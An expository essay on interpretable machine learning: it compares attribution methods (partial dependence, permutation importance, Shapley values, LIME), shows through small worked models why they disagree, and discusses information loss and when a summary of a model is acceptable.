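The definition describes a method's inputs and outputs. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens in between. It found that model-agnostic methods, despite their different notations, all follow the same four steps. The analyst draws a sample of cases, changes some of their values, obtains the model's predictions for the changed cases, and combines the predictions into a result. The methods differ mainly in how they change the data and combine the predictions.

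| Method | How the analyst changes the data | How the analyst combines the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Sets one input to the same value in every case | Averages them |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles one input among the cases | Computes the error and subtracts the original error |
| Shapley values | Fills in the inputs not yet added with values from other cases | Averages the change that an input makes, over all orders |
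| LIME | Varies the inputs around one case | Fits a linear model that gives nearby cases more weight |

LIME fits less neatly than the others. Scholbeck and colleagues call it a special case, counting the training of a second model as a way of combining predictions. Derivatives fit if the analyst approximates them by comparing the predictions when an input is moved slightly up and slightly down.

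When two methods give different results for the same model, an analyst can use the scheme to look for the step where the methods differ. A very small model can show this.

### One function, three summaries

Suppose a model takes two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and outputs their product, $f = x_1x_2$. The output is 1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ. The true labels also equal $f$, so the model makes no mistakes.

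**Partial dependence on $x_1$.** The analyst sets $x_1$ to a value $v$ in every case and averages over $x_2$:

$$PD_1(v)=\mathbb{E}[v\,X_2]=\tfrac12\,(v)(1)+\tfrac12\,(v)(-1)=0$$

The result is 0 for $v = 1$ and for $v = -1$, so the curve is flat.

**Permutation importance of $x_1$.** Before shuffling, the mean squared error is 0. Shuffling replaces $X_1$ with a value $\tilde X_1$ that has the same distribution but no connection to the case. The new error is

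$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde X_1X_2-X_1X_2)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[X_2^2(\tilde X_1-X_1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde X_1-X_1)^2\big]$$

because $X_2^2$ is always 1. Half the time the shuffled value happens to equal the original and the squared difference is 0. Otherwise one value is 1 and the other is −1, and the squared difference is 4. The average is 2, so shuffling raises the error from 0 to 2. Scholbeck and colleagues define importance as this difference. Fisher and colleagues' ratio would require dividing by zero here.

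**Shapley values at (1, 1).** Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in $S$. With neither input known, it is 0. With one input known, the other is still equally likely to be 1 or −1, so it is 0 again. With both known, it is 1. There are two possible orders, so the share of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(1)=\tfrac12$$

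By the same calculation, $x_2$ also receives ½. The shares add up to 1, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

The flat curve and the error are both correct, but they measure different things. The curve shows that the average prediction does not vary with $x_1$, while the error shows how much this model's accuracy depends on having the right value of $x_1$ for each case. Someone who saw only the curve might conclude that the model ignores $x_1$, and someone who saw only the error would conclude that the model depends on it heavily. The Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average between the two inputs.

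The curve is flat because changing $x_1$ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when $x_2$ is 1 and lowers it by 2 when $x_2$ is −1, so the two effects cancel. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that partial dependence can obscure relationships when inputs interact like this, and they recommend drawing a separate curve for each case.

Even methods with the same name can give different results. Scholbeck and colleagues describe a second kind of importance, the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve. This value is 0 for $x_1$, whereas its permutation importance is 2. *Methods Overview* lists another method, which removes an input, trains a new model without it, and records how much the error grows. The best model that uses only $x_2$ always predicts 0 and has an error of 1. An analyst could therefore report the importance of $x_1$ as 0, 1 or 2.

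The three numbers are useful to different people. An engineer would use the figure of 2 to see that this model fails badly if the sensor for $x_1$ breaks. A researcher deciding whether to pay for measuring $x_1$ would need the figure of 1, because a new model could adapt to the absence of $x_1$. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) lists refitting without an input as one way to check whether that input is associated with the outcome once the other inputs are known.

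The same difficulty arises in explaining a single prediction. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes pure, partial and full effects by how much of an interaction each includes. At (1, 1), the pure effect of $x_1$ is 0, the change when it is the first input known. The full effect is 1, the change when it is the last. The Shapley value is the partial effect, ½, because it averages the change over both orders.

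### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Bordt and colleagues concentrate on post-hoc methods that explain predictions, but they also apply the idea to mechanistic interpretability. A network's activations on a set of examples are a dataset, so researchers who train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on them are literally doing statistics. The main difference is that the formula for Shapley values is the same for every model, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually take one network and search for an informative statistic about it.

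The extension requires a change to the definition, because activations depend on how a network computes its output. Two small networks illustrate this:

$$A = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)-1$$

$$B = 1-\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)-\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

Both networks equal $x_1x_2$ on all four possible inputs. The two maximums in each network are its hidden neurons. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on these neurons to detect whether both inputs are 1. In network A, the first neuron is 2 for (1, 1) and 0 for every other input, so the probe works perfectly. In network B, both neurons are 0 for (1, 1) and also for (−1, −1), so no probe can tell these two inputs apart.

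The probe therefore summarises the network, and the four outputs alone do not determine the probe's result. Bordt and colleagues allow for this in a footnote on methods for deep networks, where they would replace the set of functions with the set of possible parameters. With that change, probes fit well. Sparse autoencoders do too, except that their results are not short, because the dictionary usually has more items than the layer has neurons. The dictionary is simpler only in that few items are active for any one input.

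### Why a summary is not yet an explanation

Test error also fits the definition, since it takes a model and a distribution of cases and returns one number. Bordt and colleagues list it as an example, along with fairness measures and the error left when a simple function approximates a complicated one. Most people would not say that test error explains a model. The definition also covers useless summaries, such as the third decimal place of a model's average output.

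Explanation methods overlap closely with fairness measures. Suppose that $x_1$ records which of two groups an applicant belongs to, and that the bank approves a loan when $f = 1$. One common fairness measure is the difference between the groups' approval rates. Both groups have a rate of one half, so the difference is 0. The flat partial dependence curve shows the same fact, because the inputs are independent. Although an auditor would call the difference a fairness measure and a data scientist would call the curve an explanation, neither reveals that the bank would reverse its decision on every applicant if that applicant belonged to the other group.

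Bordt and colleagues accept that a statistic's form alone does not establish whether it is faithful or useful. They add that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive concept exact and the relationship between the two is clear. Test error meets this condition because a low value means that the model will probably label a new case correctly. Counterfactual explanations also meet it because they show what would have to change for a different result. Another of their examples is the anchor, a rule about a few inputs that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. At (1, 1) in the small model, an anchor has to include both inputs because fixing only one does not determine the output.

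It is just as important that users know which questions such a summary does not answer. Anyone who understands what a counterfactual is can see why one applicant's counterfactual may be useless to another.

The condition is itself vague, because Bordt and colleagues do not say how "clear" a relationship must be, or to whom. The link between Shapley values and credit for a prediction may be clear to a statistician but not to a loan applicant. The condition still improves on the word "interpretable", because it lets people argue about one statistic and one question at a time. This improvement falls short of what Bordt and colleagues claim, which is that the statistical view resolves many of the field's foundational debates.

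### Two ways to argue for an interpretation

Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive concept, because the concept is not part of any formal theory. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to a proof.

When people start from different ideas and reach the same answer, they have probably found what they were looking for. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to define exactly which functions a person could compute by following fixed rules. Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine, Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions, and Kurt Gödel worked with systems of equations. All three approaches turned out to define exactly the same functions.

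The other is derivation, in which supporters list the properties that any acceptable formula must have and then prove that only one formula has them all. The physicist Richard Cox did this for degrees of belief in 1946. He required, for instance, that two valid ways of calculating the same degree of belief give the same answer, and showed that degrees of belief must then follow the laws of probability.

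Shapley values are the field's best candidate for a method that can be derived. Lundberg and Lee report that only one solution in their class of additive attributions has a set of desirable properties. The small model shows how such a proof works. If the shares must add up to the prediction minus the average, which is 1, and inputs with interchangeable roles must receive equal shares, then each input must receive ½ at (1, 1).

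But these requirements apply only after someone has decided what the model predicts when an input is missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this often the most consequential choice in the whole calculation. In the derivation above, a missing input took a random value. An analyst could instead replace it with a fixed reference value. With the reference (−1, −1), the predictions are 1 with neither input known, −1 with either one alone, and 1 with both, so

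$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1-1)+\tfrac12\big(1-(-1)\big)=0$$

and $x_2$ also gets 0. With the reference (−1, 1), only $x_1$ differs from the case at hand, and the shares are 2 and 0. All these results satisfy the same requirements, and averaging over the four possible references gives back ½ and ½.

Correlated inputs make the choice harder. Suppose another model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. If the analyst draws missing values independently, $x_1$ gets all the credit at (1, 1). If the analyst instead infers the missing input from the known one, each gets ½, because knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$. The second answer gives half the credit to an input the model never uses. That is reasonable if the question is which inputs carry the information behind the prediction, but misleading if the question is what the model responds to. Unlike Cox's theorem, the derivation of Shapley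 values leaves this choice to the user, so it is incomplete as an argument that they measure importance.

### Evidence that attribution methods diverge

Convergence would help, if different attribution methods agreed in practice. Bordt and colleagues cite two studies to show that they do not.

#### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to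 one explanation and against it according to another. The interviewees did not mind differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of them said were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these remarks into six measures. The simplest is the overlap between the $k$ most important features in two explanations:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

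Stricter versions also require a feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values), alter the inputs. The other four use derivatives. They are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input), Gradient × Input, and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input). For methods that rely on random samples, the researchers used enough samples for the results to settle, so chance should explain little of the disagreement.

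The methods often disagreed, but not always. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with seven features for each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

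For the COMPAS data, feature agreement compares the top five of only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6 even for unrelated methods. LIME and KernelSHAP also share most of their steps, since both hide patches of the picture and fit a weighted linear model to the results. Their high agreement on photographs is therefore less striking than the convergence among definitions of computability.

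Krishna and colleagues also found a regular pattern on the tabular data. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. They suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, as methods find it harder to recover the true explanation and produce different false ones. The pattern has a simpler explanation, which a linear model makes visible. Suppose a bank computes

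$$\text{score}=2\times\text{income in thousands of pounds}-30\times\text{missed payments}$$

and an applicant has an income of £40,000 and one missed payment. The gradient is 2 for income and −30 for missed payments, so missed payments come first. SmoothGrad gives the same numbers, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Gradient × Input gives 80 and −30, so income comes first, and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives exactly the same result. No method has made an approximation or an error. The gradient measures what one more unit of each input would do, and the other pair measures how much each input contributes compared with having none of it.

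#### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In the last part of the study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of their answers, they said the two mostly or completely disagreed, but the researchers had picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement, so the figure does not estimate how common disagreement is. About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the result matched intuition. When explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient × Input in 7%.

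Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would measure how well each explanation matched the model. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, but that is only 12 of 14 people. None of the quoted strategies begins with checking what each method measures, which would have cleared up the disagreement in the bank example.

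#### One person, one model, four explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shares three authors with the paper on applied statistics. The researchers trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied four attribution methods to its prediction for one person. The version of SHAP for decision trees gave age a large share of the attribution. DiCE, which derives attributions from counterfactuals, ranked capital gains first. In a footnote, the researchers anticipate the objection that the comparison is unfair because the methods measure different aspects of the function, and reply that this difference is their point.

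Counterfactual explanations avoid the dispute over credit, but a single decision can have many of them. Even the small model has two at (1, 1), since changing either input reverses the output and both changes are equally small. On a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features each, Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant. All of them are true, and the definition of a counterfactual does not determine which one to give the applicant.

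They argue that this freedom is harmless when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers look for faults in their own model, but dangerous when a bank has to justify a refusal to someone who may sue. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself without falsifying anything. In the example with two groups of applicants, the bank could publish the flat partial dependence curve and truthfully say that average approval does not vary with group. They add that an examiner with enough access to check the explanation could skip it and test the decisions directly.

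#### Follow-up work

Later studies have mostly investigated the source of the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey trace it to assumptions that users seldom see, such as the reference input or the size of the neighbourhood, and conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. In their view, the question of which of two explanations is correct usually has no answer until someone specifies which properties an attribution should have. They want papers to report those choices alongside every ranking or heatmap.

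Settings alone can produce the whole range of answers. Suppose that a simplified LIME explains the small model at (1, 1) by fitting a linear model to all four cases. It gives a weight of 1 to the case itself, $a$ to a case that differs in one input, and $a^2$ to the case that differs in both. The best fit gives each input the slope

$$\frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

If all cases count equally ($a = 1$), the slopes are 0. If $a = \tfrac13$, they are ½, the same as the Shapley values, and as $a$ approaches 0 they approach 1. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies models that detect floods in radar images, likewise counts differences between settings of one method as part of the disagreement problem. It adds that explanations that agree closely can still all be wrong.

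Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, attribute disagreement between comparable methods to how the methods treat interactions and dependent inputs. They propose dividing the cases into regions where these effects are small. In the small model, an analyst could look only at cases with $x_2 = 1$. The output then equals $x_1$, and the pure, partial and full effects of $x_1$ at (1, 1) are all 1, so the methods agree and give $x_2$ no credit. But the analyst could equally have looked at cases with $x_1 = 1$, where the methods agree in giving $x_2$ all the credit. The regions are useful because they make the question more precise, but agreement within a region does not show that it was the right question.

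Some disagreement between explanation methods may come from poor estimation rather than from differences in what they measure. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how SHAP and LIME respond when an analyst sorts age into bands. Changes in SHAP's attribution to age correlated with changes in the prediction at between 0.42 and 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. This gap would be expected if SHAP tracks the level of the output and LIME measures a local slope. But LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs, and the experiment could not rule out that this noise hid a real effect.

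Explanations can also differ because the models differ, even when their predictions match. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. The explanation method may still be describing each model correctly, since two functions can reach the same answer in different ways.

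#### What the divergence proves

Bordt and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods cannot all be exact versions of the same intuitive concept, and that they therefore lack an interpretation. The first conclusion follows from the evidence, but the second does not, because methods that diverge may each have a different interpretation. For example, the mean and median of a country's incomes can differ by thousands of pounds, and both have clear interpretations. Similarly, permutation importance measures how much worse a model would do if an input were scrambled, which an engineer might want to know.

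Shapley values are harder to defend in this way. They answer an exact question about how much learning an input changes the expected prediction, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be learned, but hardly anyone had that question before the method existed. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what to change or whether the refusal was fair. The disagreement between explanation methods therefore shows that "which features are important?" is too vague to have one answer, but it doesn't settle whether each method answers some better question.

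### The comparison with p-values

People misread even summaries that have a sound interpretation. In statistics, the standard example is the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) were true. Many scientists read it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If their tests detect 80% of the drugs that work, they will find 80 real effects. They will also get about 45 significant results from the 900 useless drugs. So 36% of the 125 significant results are false, although a reader who misunderstands p-values would expect at most 5%.

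Bordt and colleagues use the comparison to argue that if trained scientists misread a number whose correct meaning is in every textbook, they will surely misread numbers whose meaning nobody has stated. They list several such errors from the literature, where users have assumed that an input with zero attribution is irrelevant, that a model is fair if a protected characteristic such as race gets zero attribution, and that explanations reveal causes in the real world. The first error resembles the belief that a non-significant result proves there is no effect. In the small model, both inputs had a Shapley value of 0 at (1, 1) with the reference (−1, −1), although changing either one reverses the output.

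Bordt and colleagues therefore advise authors to state which questions a method can answer. An auditor who wants to know about fairness should use a fairness measure rather than try to infer it from attributions. Most explanations, like most statistics, need a trained reader, though counterfactuals may be an exception. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can supply the missing meaning. The mean and the median answer different questions, so running both on standard datasets would not settle which is better. Benchmarks can still show how a method behaves, and statistical tests can check particular claims made with it.

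The comparison also weakens part of their case, because people still misread the p-value even though it has had a precise interpretation for a century. A precise interpretation gives teachers and reviewers a standard for correcting errors, which users of many attribution methods lack. But experience with p-values suggests that stating what a summary means will not by itself stop people from reading it as the answer to the question they care about.

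### Explanations modelled on those that people give

The main alternative that Bordt and colleagues discuss models explanation on conversation between people. When a colleague makes a surprising decision, people ask why and expect to hear the factors that mattered. On this view, a machine learning system should explain itself in the same way, and its users could then understand it, work with it and come to trust it as they would a person. Miller's survey supports part of this view with evidence that people want a few relevant causes and a contrast with some alternative. Researchers in a related school design explanations around the needs of particular users and regard explanation as essential for people to trust and adopt these systems.

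Bordt and colleagues answer that the similarity between the two kinds of explanation is superficial. An analyst computes Shapley values from a function, and the formula determines what they mean, even if a list of them looks like a list of someone's reasons. They suspect that the word "explanation" encourages people to confuse the two. They also think that trust and understanding are much too broad for any single statistic to capture, and that the field has disappointed people by promising them. They do agree with the user-centred researchers that the work should begin with questions people actually have.

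In an earlier paper, Bordt, Finck and colleagues give another reason to doubt that trust carries over. People trust someone's explanations partly because the relationship continues. A doctor has a motive to be truthful because giving false reasons risks being found out and losing the patient's confidence. An applicant who receives one automated explanation from a bank usually has no further exchange in which to test it, and the bank has little to lose.

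These are good objections to treating attributions as reasons. They are weaker against the idea that explanations should suit the people who receive them, because a summary can be both exact and conversational. For example, "You would have got the loan on an income of £45,000" is a statistic of a function by Bordt and colleagues' definition, and it is also something a helpful loan officer would say.

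Language models make the difference between the two views easier to see. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it can reply in fluent sentences that sound like a person's reasons. Formally, the reply is the model's output for another input. It may or may not describe what produced the first answer, and a researcher must examine the model or test its behaviour to find out.

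## Information loss and when it is acceptable

A statistic of a function is usually much shorter than the function, so it cannot contain everything about it. To define the loss exactly, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that a model might be. A summary $T$ loses information about $\mathcal{F}$ if there are two different functions $f$ and $g$ in the set for which

$$T(f)=T(g)$$

Someone who has only the summary cannot tell which of the two the model is, and so cannot recover the model from it.

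### Different functions with the same summary

The model $f = x_1x_2$ shares its summaries with functions that behave quite differently, such as the constant function 0 and $h = (x_1+x_2)/2$.

| Input | $x_1x_2$ | Constant 0 | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The constant function has the same partial dependence curves as the product, flat at 0 for both inputs, although the two functions differ in every row.

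The function $h$ makes the same prediction as the product at (1, 1) and also has the same Shapley values there. Its average is 0, and its expected output is ½ when one input is known to be 1, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12-0\big)+\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac12$$

and $x_2$ gets ½ as well. Yet at (−1, −1) the product gives 1 and $h$ gives −1. An applicant at (1, 1) who receives the prediction and both Shapley values cannot work out whether changing both inputs would reverse the decision.

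Counting dimensions shows that no cleverer choice of weights could have prevented this. A function on these four inputs is a list of four numbers. Call them $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, in the order of the table. The Shapley values at (1, 1) are then

$$\phi_1=\frac{3a+b-3c-d}{8},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{3a-3b+c-d}{8}$$

Both formulas are linear in the function's four outputs, and any linear rule that turns four numbers into two gives the same result for a family of functions with at least 4 − 2 = 2 dimensions. Here, adding a constant or any multiple of the function $k$ leaves both Shapley values unchanged, where $k$ is 0 at (1, 1), 1 where the inputs differ, and −2 at (−1, −1). For example, $h$ is $x_1x_2 + k$. The function $x_1x_2 + 10k$ also predicts 1 at (1, 1) and has the same Shapley values there, but its output at (−1, −1) is −19. For the bank's model, which has 1,024 possible inputs, ten Shapley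 values leave at least 1,014 dimensions undetermined.

A nonlinear rule could avoid the merging in principle, for example by interleaving the digits of four numbers into one long number, but nobody could read the result.

The loss also depends on what else the analyst knows. If every output must be 1 or −1, there are only 16 possible functions, and the two partial dependence curves identify 14 of them. The remaining two, $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$, have the same flat curves, although their outputs are opposite for every applicant.

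### The case for accepting the loss

People cannot picture a function of a hundred inputs, so visualising one means losing some information. Offert (2017) argued in *I know it when I see it*, an early statement of this point, that an intuitive understanding of a model depends on visualising it, usually in no more than three dimensions. Someone must therefore reduce the dimensions before anyone can interpret the result. Offert noted that a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss limits the loss. But the theorem helps little with visualisation, because a standard version needs about 330 dimensions to keep the squared distances between 1,000 points within 50% of their true values.

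Offert thought the process had a drawback. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they often get noise, so they add a rule that favours natural-looking images. Part of the resulting picture then comes from the rule rather than the network.

Statisticians routinely accept similar losses. Bordt and colleagues point out that the mean and the median are useful for studying incomes because their limits are well known. A few huge incomes can distort the mean, for instance, and neither number shows whether the distribution is lopsided. Incomes of £10,000, £30,000 and £50,000 have a mean and a median of £30,000, and so do three incomes of £30,000. A government that taxes all income at 20% collects £18,000 from either group, and can work this out from the mean. If it taxes only the part above £20,000 at the same rate, the mean is not enough to work out the revenue,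 which is £8,000 from the first group and £6,000 from the second.

#### Idealised models in science

Scientists also use models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than 0.1%. In 0.07 litres, the ideal gas law gives about 356 bar and the van der Waals equation about 517 bar.

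The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses such cases to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. He states it as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original.
2. It is an imperfect representation of the original.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide much understanding.

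Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third, because good scientific models have the same faults. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

He finds the same advantages in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough to follow and shows which inputs are unimportant by giving them no weight. It also focuses on small changes, which are usually the ones an applicant could make.

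The comparison with the ideal gas law shows that an explanation can be inaccurate and still useful. It is a weaker defence of how people use LIME now, because physicists know at what pressures the gas law fails, whereas a loan applicant who receives a LIME explanation does not know how far from their own case it holds. Fleisher says only that there is no objection in principle, and he concedes that the methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present.

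#### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, proposes a standard called "bounded factivity" for scientists who use explanations to learn about the world. Under this standard, an explanation may be approximate if its users acknowledge its limits and test what they infer from it.

The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Their best model seemed to rely more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on beta cells, traditionally regarded as central to the disease. The explanations also led the researchers to measure how far the islets, the clusters that contain alpha, beta and delta cells, were from nearby fat cells. After controlling for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

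The evidence for this finding comes from the measurement rather than the explanation. A misleading explanation might have suggested the same hypothesis, and a false hypothesis would probably have failed the statistical test. The study therefore supports using lossy explanations to generate hypotheses, but it does not show that they described the model correctly. Oh also admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, so nobody can say when an explanation's limits are acceptable.

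### The case against

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be inaccurate somewhere. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, they are wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one cannot tell whether it is wrong.

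This argument is convincing for a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original on every input, but it does not cover a summary that makes a narrower claim. Such a summary can leave information out without being wrong. "You would have got the loan on an income of £45,000" can be true without reproducing any of the bank's other decisions, just as a mean can be correct without listing anyone's income. Rudin comes close to distinguishing omission from error when she proposes calling such outputs "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations.

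She also objects that even a true summary may leave out too much to make sense. Her example is a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels the network used, but a reader still cannot see why the picture would count as a dog or as a flute.

#### What attributions can reveal about a model's behaviour

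Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more specific result about using a feature attribution for one input to infer how a small change in one feature would affect the model's output. For example, a borrower may want to know whether a higher income would help.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for some baseline, which may be a set of examples or a single one. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature gets the share that its own curve would get alone. The theorem also assumes that the feature is continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the small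 range in question, and that the model could be any of a fairly rich set of functions, such as ordinary neural networks.

Under these assumptions, any attribution can occur with any model behaviour near the input. Suppose income is the only feature, the baseline is a person who earns £20,000, and the applicant earns £40,000. By completeness, the attribution to income is the difference between their predicted approval scores. Model A's score rises steadily from 0.3 at £20,000 to 0.5 at £40,000 and continues rising. Model B's score also starts at 0.3, but it peaks at 0.6 at £35,000 and is falling when it passes 0.5 at £40,000. The attribution is 0.2 in both cases, although a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B.

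Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence in the language of medical tests. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right about the least favourable of the rising models, and sensitivity the chance of being right about the least favourable of the falling ones. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

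A coin toss gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gives 0 + 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the usual methods then recover the model's behaviour exactly. It also concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than those two methods on images.

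They also prove that the gradient is completely reliable for determining whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. A gradient is no longer than a list of Shapley values and also leaves out almost everything about the model, but it keeps the information needed to answer this question. They acknowledge that two models can obviously share an attribution. Their contribution is to show that the two models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

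Their alternative is to test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input does, and an analyst wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs, with no false alarms. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Direct testing therefore takes few runs for narrow questions, but the number grows quickly as the questions get broader.

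#### Correlated inputs

A summary can also mislead because of the cases used to compute it. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that shuffling feature values can create unrealistic cases, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment. The model has had little or no training on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

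Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, that each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the correct output is their shared value. The models $x_1$ and $3x_1-2x_2$ are both right every time. If the analyst shuffles $x_1$ alone, half the new cases have unequal inputs, which never happens in reality. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 2 for the first model and from 0 to 18 for the second. Measured by this increase, $x_1$ is nine times as important in the second model as in the first, although the two models agree on every real case.

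Conditional versions of the method avoid creating impossible cases by shuffling an input only among cases where the other inputs have the same values. Here, this changes nothing, so both inputs get an importance of 0 in both models. That is correct if the question is whether an input adds anything to the other, but a reader might conclude that the models use neither. If the analyst shuffles the two inputs together, as Molnar and colleagues suggest for groups of related inputs, the importance of the pair is 2 for both models.

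### Conditions for an acceptable loss

Information loss alone does not settle the argument, because the ideal gas law and a misleading saliency map both leave things out. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for what separates good cases from bad ones. Her bad example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The shortcut attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. By contrast, the false assumption in the ideal gas law concerns interactions that hardly affect the pressure under ordinary conditions.

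These cases suggest three conditions for using a summary as the answer to a question:

1. The analyst fixes the question before choosing the summary.
2. What the summary discards does not bear on that question.
3. The analyst measures the remaining error.

Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 random inputs to predict an unrelated outcome. The model had so little data that it learned chance patterns. Permutation importance on new data rated every input as irrelevant, because none improved the predictions. SHAP showed that the model was using several of them. The first result is right for someone who wants to know which inputs help predict the outcome, and the second for someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. An analyst should choose between these questions before seeing the results, because otherwise they can report whichever result is more convenient.

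**Discarding only what is irrelevant.** This condition has an exact form. Let $Q(f)$ be the answer to the question when the model is $f$. The summary settles the question if, for all functions $f$ and $g$ that the model might be,

$$T(f)=T(g)\ \Rightarrow\ Q(f)=Q(g)$$

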